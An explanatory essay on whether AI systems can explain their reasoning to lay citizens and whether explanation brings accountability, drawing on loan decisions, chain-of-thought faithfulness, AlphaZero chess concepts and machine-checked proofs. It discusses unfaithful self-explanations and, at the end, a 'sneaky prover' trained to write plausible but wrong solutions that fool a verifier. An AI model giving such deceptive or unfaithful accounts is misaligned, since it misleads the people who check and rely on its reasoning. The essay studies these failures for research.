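# Can advanced AI explain its reasoning to ordinary citizens, and does an explanation make anyone accountable?

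## What it means for an AI to explain itself and for someone to answer for it

Explainable artificial intelligence is research into making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It developed around machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from large numbers of examples, so even its programmers may be unable to state those rules. Lawyers, regulators and philosophers work on the problem alongside computer scientists because organisations use such programs to help decide who gets credit, a job interview or a benefit payment. They want explanations that let people understand these decisions. They often hope that explaining a decision will also make someone answerable for it, but it does not always do so.

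### A refused loan

A woman applies to a bank for a loan, a machine-learning model scores her application, and the bank refuses her. The bank could tell her four different things.

A bank that uses a model to refuse a woman a loan could tell her the result, perhaps with her score and the cut-off for approval. It could give a justification, meaning reasons why the refusal is right, such as that a bank should lend only to people who can repay and that on her income she probably could not. It could describe the process by which the model turned her details into a score. Or it could tell her what would have changed the result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant on £30,000 a year who learns that the bank would have lent to her at £45,000. This is a *counterfactual*, a version of the case with one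 or more facts changed to see whether the decision changes.

People most easily confuse the justification for a decision with the process that produced it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) separates the factors that led to a decision from the further claim that the decision was right and just. Frederick Schauer's *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), for example, reports a widely held, though contested, view that judges often reach an outcome first and look for legal support afterwards. On that view, a written opinion can justify a ruling well and still be a poor record of how the judge reached it.

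A counterfactual is attractive because anyone who can run the model again with different figures can find one, without knowing how the model works inside. The model may consist of millions of connected variables, which Wachter and colleagues think are extremely hard to convey to a layperson in a form she could reason with. They want an explanation to help her understand the decision, contest it, and see what to change next time. The £45,000 figure helps her see what to change. It is a weaker basis for contesting the decision, because she still doesn't know whether her postcode also counted against her, or whether somebody else on £30,000 got the loan.

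Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases were decided differently. For instance, a bank may properly treat income as decisive, but it should worry us if income counts heavily for one applicant and hardly at all for a similar one. Their survey of US law found that when human decision-makers are legally required to explain a decision, they typically have to show whether and how particular inputs affected the outcome. They concluded that AI systems could generally meet the same standard, though doing so would sometimes be burdensome.

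### How a language model gets to its words

A scoring model returns a number, while a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, returns text that may include an explanation of the model's own answer.

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. It passes these lists through many layers, each of which multiplies and adds using values learned in training and mixes in information from other tokens. It then produces a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. An *activation* is the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at one point in this process, such as after the twentieth layer at the word "income". A single number in that list need not correspond to anything people have a word for. *Interpretability*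 is research that explains a model's behaviour by examining the computation inside it.

Many models also write out their working before they answer, in text called the *chain of thought*. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a right triangle whose shorter sides measure 5 cm and 12 cm. When a user asks for the perimeter, a typical model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras (25 + 144 = 169), takes the square root to get 13, and adds the sides up to 30 cm. Each written step becomes part of the input for the steps after it, so the working often improves the answer. But the text doesn't show how the model got 13. The model may have worked out the square root, or it may have learned in training that 5, 12 and 13 go together, and the written steps could look the same either way.

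Barez and colleagues require each stated step to be not only logically sound but also causally relevant, meaning that the conclusion would change if someone replaced the step with its opposite. Together, the steps must also be complete, disclosing everything that made a difference to the answer, but they don't need a line of text for every internal operation.

A *self-explanation* is any account that a model gives of its own answer, either in its chain of thought or when a user asks afterwards. Accounts given afterwards call for extra caution because the model generates them as new text, with no guarantee that they report the earlier computation. *Monitorability* is a more modest notion, the extent to which a reader can tell from the chain of thought what the model is doing or about to do. Even a very incomplete chain of thought can be enough to see that a model is about to delete a file,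 as long as the plan to delete appears in it.

### Legible, plausible, faithful, binding

An explanation is *legible* if its intended reader can follow it, and *plausible* if it sounds reasonable to a person. A false explanation can be both. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reports what produced the answer. A stated reason is *binding* if the system also follows it in other cases where it applies.

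Suppose the model marks our applicant down for her postcode, but the bank tells her that her income is too low. This explanation is legible and plausible, but it isn't faithful, because the model marked her down for her postcode, or binding, because the bank lends to others who earn the same. If the bank instead sends her every number in the calculation, the explanation is faithful, but she can't read it, it doesn't persuade her of anything, and it gives her no rule for the next case.

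Examples of the other combinations are a little harder to construct. "You applied on a Tuesday" is legible but not plausible. A page of statistical jargon may be plausible but not legible, because it can sound authoritative to someone who cannot understand it. A reason can also be binding without being faithful. If a model uses only the length of a person's credit history, it might reject everyone under 21. The reason "you are under 21" would then hold for every such applicant, even though the model never used anyone's age.

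In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew on earlier work to distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones, and complained that researchers kept conflating the two. They worried about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, because the judge will act on it.

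Jacovi and Goldberg also show why asking users whether an explanation helped cannot establish that it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the system reached its answer. A system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights would not reflect how the system reached any answer. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They do not expect perfect faithfulness, since an explanation approximates the model's process and so loses information. They would rather have researchers measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs.

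The term "binding" comes from law. Schauer points out that a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. If I say I'm carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast, I imply that I'll carry one whenever rain is forecast. If I say I give to Oxfam because it feeds starving children, a friend whose charity also feeds starving children can fairly ask me for money. I can refuse if I find a difference between the charities or don't have the money, but I have to give some reason. Courts take on the same presumptive commitment when they give reasons, and they sometimes fail to honour it. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce agreements that barred sales of homes on grounds of race, reasoning that private discrimination becomes an act of the state when the state's courts enforce it. The Court was later unwilling to apply that reasoning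 to wills, contracts and trespass generally.

This seems to me at least as demanding a test as faithfulness, and a more useful one for a public body, because people who can't read a judge's mind can still compare one ruling with the next.

This also applies to language models, with one difference. A court knows that it has committed itself, and lawyers will remind it. For a model, "binding" means only that the model behaves consistently, and a new version may not.

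Researchers test for that regularity by prediction. *Self-CTRL* (2026) counts an explanation as useful if it helps an outsider predict what the model will do on related inputs. Its example is a model that refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". An auditor given an accurate statement of this silly policy would know exactly where the model refuses too much and where too little. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a second AI model predicted a first model's answers to altered questions, with and without the first model's explanation. Fluent explanations did not reliably improve the predictions. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, supplied the fact whose absence a model had given as its reason, and got mixed results on small models.

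### Explanation as one part of accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined it narrowly as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be a fine or merely bad publicity, and they need only be possible. Bovens holds that without possible consequences the actor is only providing information, though some scholars consider reporting and debate sufficient.

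If the bank is the actor, a truthful, readable letter to the applicant supplies one part of this relation, and only if the bank has to send it. If she cannot ask a follow-up question, and no ombudsman or court can find against the bank, the letter informs her but does not make the bank accountable. Publishing the model's code would not be enough either, because transparency gives a forum material to examine but does not oblige any particular forum to examine it.

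People can also face consequences without giving an explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite strict liability in US product law, under which a person injured by a badly designed product can recover damages whatever the maker's reasons for the design. Strict liability does not involve the questioning that Bovens requires, but somebody still pays, and the opacity of a system does not excuse them.

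The bank is the actor here, because a language model can write the letter but has no licence or money to lose. In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Loi and Spielkamp (2021) treat automation as delegation by people, who remain responsible for having delegated. They show how this goes wrong with the example of a recruiter in a public office who ranks candidates with software. Her training did not cover the software's limitations, and her managers leave her no time to work without it. When a rejected candidate asks why, she truthfully replies that the ranking looked like the fairest method available. That answer should not satisfy anyone, because she does not know that the software is unreliable for this post. Punishing only her would leave her managers unpunished, and the candidate may have no right to question them.

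### Who has to understand

Loi and Spielkamp note that explainability is relative to the abilities of the user, so calling a system explainable makes little sense without saying to whom. A *lay citizen* is someone without technical training in AI who is affected by a decision or entitled to judge it as a member of the public. Experts include the engineers who build and audit a system and the professionals who know its subject, such as grandmasters in chess. Representatives and courts act for citizens. They may understand the technology no better than a lay citizen does, but they can call experts, demand documents and impose consequences.

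Public accountability can therefore be direct, through disclosure to everyone, or indirect, through auditors. Loi and Spielkamp accept both. When it is indirect, citizens have to trust the auditors' interpretation, and the auditors often lack the power to act on what they find. Bovens observes that many audit bodies can expose mismanagement but have to leave enforcement to parliament.

An explanation that serves an expert may mislead a lay reader. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) compare the simplified models that researchers fit to complex systems with Newtonian physics, which works for everyday engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. For figures close to our applicant's, a simple formula might correctly show that each extra £1,000 of income adds two points to her score. At twice her income, the same £1,000 might add nothing.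 An analyst knows the formula has this limit, but an applicant may assume the bank uses it to decide.

More capable systems are harder to explain. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between how simple an approximation is, how many cases it covers and how accurate it is. A system that succeeds by picking up many subtle irregularities is hard to describe briefly in a way that stays accurate across many cases. A reader can check a weak system's answer by working it out herself, but she loses that check when a system finds correct answers that no person had found, and she may lack the concepts needed to understand them. A summary she can follow then has to leave things out, possibly including what the conclusion depended on. The system may also become a better writer, which would make its explanations more plausible without making them more faithful to how it reached its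 answers.

The distance does not necessarily grow everywhere. A capable model may also be a better teacher, and the loan applicant can learn how an extra £15,000 would have affected the decision without understanding any of the bank's mathematics. The distance matters most where people have to judge the reasoning itself.

This report uses chess and machine-checked mathematics to examine whether people can learn to understand reasoning that is correct but unfamiliar, and which people can. It then turns to experiments on language models, from simple addition to reasoning the models don't write out, to examine whether stated reasons are faithful and binding. Finally, it uses citizens' juries, a refused phone contract, two welfare systems and a 2026 security incident to examine what explanations do for lay citizens and whether anyone has to answer for the result.

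## AlphaZero's chess ideas taught to grandmasters

Chess programs have played better than any human since the late 1990s, and serious players train with them. A program shows the best move it found and the likely continuation, but not the reasons for the move in terms a player would use. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) quotes Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, as saying that people can still disagree with the programs but have "lost the ability to explain why".

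AlphaZero, built by the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who is winning. A search program uses the network to explore what might follow each move, then picks the move whose continuations look best. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that the network had learned to represent many of the concepts human players use. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that the network represented but human players lacked, and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

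### Finding an idea as a direction

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task, and they assume that the network stores it as a direction in its activations. To find a concept, they start with a position where AlphaZero's search has examined two lines of play, the one it chose and a worse one. They run the positions along both lines through the network and record each position's activation, which is a list of numbers. Then they look for another list of the same length, *v*, that scores the chosen line above the worse line at every step. They score a position by multiplying each number in its activation by the matching number in *v* and adding up the results.

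Suppose an activation had only three numbers, and at some step they were (2, 5, 1) on the chosen line and (2, 1, 4) on the worse one. Then *v* = (0, 1, 0) would work, because it scores the chosen line 5 and the worse line 1. In one of the layers they studied, an activation has 16,384 numbers, so very many choices of *v* would work. They take the one whose entries have the smallest total, ignoring minus signs, which makes most of them zero. They also compare the chosen line with worse lines that branch off a move or two later, which rules out more choices of *v*. For a plan that works by preventing something, they reverse the condition.

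Researchers can then use *v* to search for other positions where it separates AlphaZero's choice from a worse line. These positions serve as examples of the concept, which the method does not describe in words.

A direction found this way may be useless, or it may represent something every player already knows. The researchers therefore started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters.

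The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one in fewer than a fifth of the concept's example positions, trained it on some of the examples, and tested it on the rest. Training on ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less, so the network was learning something more specific from the examples than how to play good chess. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

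The second filter tests for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted the independent directions each set of activations covered. In the layer with 16,384 numbers, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reproduced its *v* more accurately than the human ones did, which removed a further 27.1%. Because the filter compares only the games played, an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to use could still pass as new.

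### A bishop that takes the long way round

In one puzzle, White has a bishop to bring into the game. The grandmaster chose the natural square, where the bishop helps to control the centre (Be3 in chess notation). AlphaZero moved the bishop further (Bg5) and predicted that Black would push a pawn one square to chase it away. The bishop then drops back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This looks like a waste of time, because the only difference from playing the natural move at once is that one black pawn stands a square further forward.

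Black's king is about to shelter behind that pawn and its neighbours. A few moves later, in the line AlphaZero expected, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Most players would avoid this trade, since they usually count a queen as nine points and a knight and a bishop together as six. But the advanced pawn leaves Black's king vulnerable, so White has the better position despite the lost points. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would lose the game.

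This is a good counterfactual because changing one fact about the board reverses the conclusion. Someone who has never played chess can more or less follow it.

A second puzzle belongs to the same concept. White makes a quiet queen move (Qd2), and several moves later gives up a pawn right beside its own king in order to open up the position. What does this have to do with the bishop? Schut and colleagues concede that the answer is perhaps not immediately clear. Their own attempt at a description is that the concept exploits the opponent's weaknesses through tactics to reach longer-term goals, often by improving where the pieces stand, and they warn that these words may not capture it. So it is possible to explain each move, but nobody has managed to say in any precise way what makes the two moves instances of one idea. (Researchers have since tried to translate activations directly into text,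 though in language models.)

### The test with four grandmasters

The four grandmasters all held, or had once held, a world championship title. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same ones. In the first round they tried to solve four puzzles per concept. In the second they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the continuation it predicted. In the third they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were or labelled the puzzles by concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

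| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from 13 right out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. The player who missed the bishop move went from none right out of four to two on that concept.

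These numbers are encouraging but small. If teaching had no effect and each of the ten concept scores that changed was equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would rise about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles can't produce one below about 0.3. The gain might still be real, but it is much less certain than reported.

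A bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared it with one trained on ordinary positions. They made no such comparison for the grandmasters, so they can't rule out that the players improved for reasons unrelated to the particular concepts. The later puzzles may have been easier by chance, since the puzzles were randomly split between rounds, with only four per concept. Or, after a dozen surprising solutions, the players may have learned to distrust the natural move. Schut and colleagues raise this second possibility, but reply that players at this level look for non-obvious ideas anyway. That is fair, although grandmaster 1 still missed all 12 puzzles in the first round. The researchers call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. It makes it plausible that top players can learn something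 from AlphaZero's examples, but doesn't establish that they learned these 13 ideas.

### Is this understanding?

If the players did learn the concepts, they could recognise a kind of position and find the right move for it, but they had no statement of the idea behind it.

There is a decent case that the players understood what they were taught. They solved positions they hadn't seen, so they weren't just remembering answers. They could also say sensible things about individual moves. One explained that the quiet queen move kept a black knight off a good square, protected a pawn, and put the queen in a better place for the later pawn sacrifice. Chess coaches already teach in much this way, giving students a batch of puzzles on a theme. A student who then wins games with the theme seems to understand it, even if she can't define it.

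A coach, however, can usually name the theme. Someone who understands an idea can usually also say roughly when it stops applying, and the grandmasters probably couldn't have done that here, since even the researchers struggled to say what the two puzzles had in common. The earlier version of AlphaZero, which had only been trained to copy the finished version's moves, also passed much the same test by choosing those moves in new positions. Passing the test therefore doesn't show whether a person has grasped the reason for a move.

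The grandmasters probably did gain a practical understanding, the kind that lets a person act well. It is a poor basis for holding anyone to account, because a dozen examples without a stated reason give a critic nothing binding to cite in the next case. The examples also may not be faithful to AlphaZero's reasoning. The direction *v* correlates with AlphaZero's choices, but that doesn't show that it caused them, and Schut and colleagues list establishing such causal links among the known difficulties for concept-based explanations.

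The researchers chose grandmasters because they suspected that only people at the edge of human chess knowledge could pick up ideas from beyond it. They tested no ordinary players, and they say that other learners may need a different way of teaching. A lay citizen is much further from expert knowledge. If the bank sent our refused loan applicant twelve other people's files with its decisions attached, an experienced loan officer might spot a pattern in them. The applicant probably wouldn't, and even if she did, she couldn't quote it in a complaint. She could at least watch a chess program win, and a proof that a computer has checked gives a similar assurance to people who can't follow it, but a loan decision has no comparable result that shows everyone it was right.

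### Putting a program's ideas into words

Several groups have tried to add the missing verbal explanations. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) presents QUEEN, a language model that chooses moves and explains them in ordinary language. The paper also describes 2025 work that used a language model and concepts taken from a chess program to write commentary on a given move.

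Cui and colleagues tested whether such verbal explanations help players choose better moves. For 100 chess puzzles, a language model described the strategy of Stockfish, a leading chess program, to a player who then tried to solve the puzzle. In most of the experiments the players were also language models. They played better with a description than without one, but usually worse than when they received Stockfish's lines of play as raw data, so the descriptions left out useful information. Naming the relevant concepts, such as "fork" or "king safety", typically helped very little, because a name doesn't specify what to do if the opponent replies differently. Cui and colleagues report that the descriptions also helped human players, but they caution against substituting language models for people in such tests.

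Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, set a harder test. They showed a language model positions that follow from Stockfish's best move and positions that follow from a weaker one, and asked for a property that the first group has and the second lacks. The model had to write the property as a short program, which they ran on 24 new positions. Eight of these were near misses, which begin with the good move and then go wrong. The score is the program's accuracy on its worst group (best move, weaker move or near miss), so a property true of every position scores zero.

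Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, averaged 3.1%. In one case, its explanation was essentially that the two queens stood on particular squares. That was true of all the examples it had been given, but also of every near miss, so the explanation would teach a player nothing even though it sounds like chess commentary.

Press and Golubev then had the models propose properties one at a time, tested each on 200,000 positions, and kept those that turned up more often in winning positions than in losing ones. When Fable 5 explained moves by drawing on these properties, its average rose to 29.6%. Fifteen titled players compared the old and new explanations without knowing which was which, and preferred the new ones 59.9% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, 48.5% to 70.9%, includes 50%, so they may have had no real preference. When two of them judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of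 the time, where chance would give 50%.

Press and Golubev make clear that the score doesn't measure whether an explanation reproduces the program's own reasoning. Players already have words for many of the properties the models found, such as being ahead in material or still having both bishops. Schut and colleagues had earlier argued that any description in ordinary language will resemble ideas people already have, and that a truly new concept may need a new word.

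## Machine-checked proofs that few people can follow

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model wrote. They cover 372 families of related results, in fields from number theory to statistical physics. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Many of the manuscripts come with a second version in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and published a Lean version of that too.

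A player who doubts one of AlphaZero's moves can play on and see who wins, but winning doesn't prove that the move was right. In mathematics, by contrast, a program can verify that a conclusion follows even when nobody understands the argument for it.

### What a proof checker does

A proof is a series of steps from accepted facts to a conclusion. Take the claim that two even numbers always add up to an even number. In ordinary language the proof goes like this:

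> Suppose m and n are even, so m = 2a and n = 2b for some whole numbers a and b.
> Then m + n = 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is twice a whole number, so m + n is even.

In Lean it could look like this:

```lean
theorem even_sum (m n a b : Nat) (hm : m = 2 * a) (hn : n = 2 * b) :
    m + n = 2 * (a + b) := by
  rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first two lines are the statement, which introduces four whole numbers, names the two assumptions `hm` and `hn`, and makes the claim. The last line is the proof. The command `rw`, short for "rewrite", uses `hm` to replace m with 2a and `hn` to replace n with 2b. It then uses a fact from Lean's library, `Nat.mul_add`, to turn 2(a + b) into 2a + 2b. Both sides are now identical, so the proof is finished. If the author leaves out `Nat.mul_add`, Lean reports an error, although most human readers would fill in that step without noticing.

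Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* describes how Lean does this in two stages. A large program expands shortcuts such as `rw` into a complete proof in a very small logical language. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks every step against a fixed set of rules. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether the accounts add up without knowing the business. A bug in the large program should do no harm, since the kernel would reject a faulty expansion.

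Kernels have had bugs as well. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another. The language model that wrote the proof takes no part in the check, so the check doesn't depend on how reliable or persuasive the model is.

If the kernel works properly and accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions and the axioms of Lean's logic. This guarantee covers the justification for the result, not the process that led to it. The proof is equally valid if the model found it after thousands of bad guesses. It is also as binding as a reason can be, because `even_sum` holds for every pair of even numbers and nobody can later claim an exception.

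### Whether the statement says what the theorem says

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement says what its author meant. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone typing it into Lean writes "odd numbers" instead of "primes", the claim becomes trivial (4 = 1 + 3, 6 = 1 + 5 and so on), and Lean will accept a short proof of it. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any statement can be proved from them. Research problems often rest on long chains of definitions, and an error in any one can change what the theorem means.

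On 12 November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask about any proof that somebody claims to have checked in Lean. Is the statement correct? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean itself?

Eight days later there was an enormous proof to ask them about. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified it a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they did:

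- They used the statement of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, which experts in number theory had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
- Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a file of its own, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
- Several checkers by different programmers accepted the proof. Two of these come with their own formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

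Only vetting the statement required people who understand number theory. That vetting was unusually easy because the hypothesis is famous, the author of the proof had not written its definition, and the definition fits on one line, as Xataka notes.

A less convenient case came from OpenAI, which announced on 26 October that its model had proved half of another famous problem, about whether the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics is mathematically sound. At first, no outsider could see the proof. OpenAI convened five physicists, who checked that the Lean version corresponded to the actual problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. The Lean code runs to about a million lines. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the committee on the 1,147-page version in ordinary mathematical prose, which had not been published: "we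 do not claim to fully understand" it. Vouching for the proof anyway seems reasonable if the physicists read the formal statement carefully, but everyone else has to take their reading of the prose on trust.

Even when a statement is accurate, people can disagree about whether it captures the interesting question. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation that offers $1 million for each of seven "Millennium" problems, accepts four versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. A solver can prove that smooth flows stay smooth for ever, or show that they can break down, and in the breakdown versions an outside force may push the fluid. OpenAI's proof uses such a force. The institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports, but the proof did not show whether a smooth flow can break down without an outside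 force. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed on 20 November that it can. They had not yet released a file of numerical data that their proof depends on, so nobody outside the team could fully check it.

### What mathematicians made of the papers

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 copies of the company's model, working at the same time and exchanging messages, reached the proof 88 hours after the effort began. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. For general readers, OpenAI describes the solution as a spinning vortex that spirals inwards, becomes longer and thinner "like spaghetti", and speeds up without limit while its total energy stays finite.

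A lay citizen can understand that description and find it plausible, but it would read just as well if the proof contained a fatal mistake, so it can't help her judge whether the proof is right. She depends on other people's checks. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told Superinteressante, in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, that members of the community had run the proof through checkers they built themselves and that it passed.

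Experts who wanted to understand the proof turned to the accompanying paper, but a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge reported on 6 October that the Lean code doesn't match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes the problem as unlikely to be fatal. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the paper's, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

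A mathematician who finds a gap in the paper still can't use the Lean proof to fill it, because Lean checked a different argument. The paper may well be correct too, but it does not faithfully describe the proof that Lean verified, and readers could not tell this from the certificate.

Many of the papers are also very hard to read. Buckmaster had the same trouble with an earlier result that he and Alpöge obtained with AI. Scientific American reports that the proof passed Lean's check, but that he found the models' English explanation barely readable, so the two men began working out the steps one by one and rewriting them for colleagues. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among the October results and tried to read the paper. The colleague said that as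 a journal editor he would have put it straight in the bin. OpenAI published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families.

OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version might contain errors, and it soon withdrew three manuscripts. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that they came from a cluster that had no Lean proofs. The company had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish the collection, but *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (International Business Times) reports that the group did not endorse the findings. The certification of the Riemann proof in November doesn't carry over to these papers. Each one needs its own Lean proof and its own reader to confirm that the formal statement is the right one.

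Lean can't check OpenAI's claims about how its model reached the results, because a proof contains no record of that. The company told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, but it did not release the prompts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results. He does trust the Riemann proof, though. He ran some of the Lean checks on it and puts the chance that something is wrong with it at about zero.

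### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had a similar argument half a century ago over a theorem about maps. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries sharing a border have the same colour. They supposed that some maps needed five colours, and considered the smallest of them. They showed that it must contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries. They then used a computer to show that, whichever arrangement it contained, a four-colouring of a smaller map could be extended to the whole map. Every smaller map has such a colouring, so no map needs five colours. The computation took more than a thousand hours, and no person could repeat it by hand.

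The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that no mathematician could survey the whole proof, so accepting it meant relying partly on something like an experiment. Others disliked the proof because a long list of cases shows that four colours are enough but gives little sense of why.

A good answer to Tymoczko's worry is that proofs people can read are not especially safe. Alfred Kempe published a readable proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and mathematicians believed it for 11 years until Percy Heawood found the mistake. Human referees have been unable to fully check some later proofs. Twelve referees spent four years on Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson's 1998 proof about the densest way to stack spheres, and would say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to check the proof by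 computer, which took until 2014. By then Georges Gonthier had done the same for the four-colour theorem, using a proof checker similar to Lean. His work made it hard to doubt that the theorem was true, but didn't help people understand why.

Most mathematicians never checked the results they used. In Vice's *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong*, Buzzard argues that no human knows all the details of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that mathematicians accept it because senior members of the field say it is fine. A computer check that dozens of strangers can repeat looks like an improvement on that.

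The complaint about insight is stronger for the Riemann proof, because hardly anybody had doubted the hypothesis. James Maynard of Oxford told the *New York Times* that he was 98 or 99% certain of the proof, but that mathematicians had really wanted to know why the hypothesis was true. Alpöge can't yet tell them, and he concedes that he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his own summary of them might make no sense. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* (2026) reports that Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. It also reports that Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, comparing him to someone who finds and takes down the right volume in a library of every possible book.

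Conrad has a point about responsibility. People who publish proofs have usually been able to answer questions about them, and here the author could not. Still, a bad answer from Alpöge would do little damage, because the proof has been checked by machine and the theorem's correctness no longer depends on his word. An official who signs off on a decision she can't explain has no comparable check that the decision is right.

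The gap between a lay citizen and the experts is smaller here than in chess. No one can read the 17 million lines, but with a powerful enough computer she could run a checker herself. One checker took 28 minutes on a machine running 80 threads at once, according to Xataka. She would still have to trust number theorists that the line at the top matches what Riemann meant.

### Training models to write solutions people can check

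Lean is useful where people can state a claim exactly, but nobody can write "this applicant should get the loan" in a form that Lean could verify. Another approach is to train a model to produce reasoning that people can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school arithmetic problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They use "legibility" to mean that a reader can easily check a solution, which is a somewhat stricter standard than being able to follow it.

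Their game involves a large language model and a much smaller one, the verifier, which scores how likely a solution is to be right. The large model earns a reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but they must be correct when it plays the *helpful prover* and wrong when it plays the *sneaky prover*.

Suppose Ann buys three boxes of 12 eggs and uses 7, and the problem is to find how many remain. A helpful solution multiplies 3 by 12, subtracts 7 and gets 29. A sneaky solution might include the false claim that Ann uses 7 from each box, then subtract 21 and get 15, with all the arithmetic correct.

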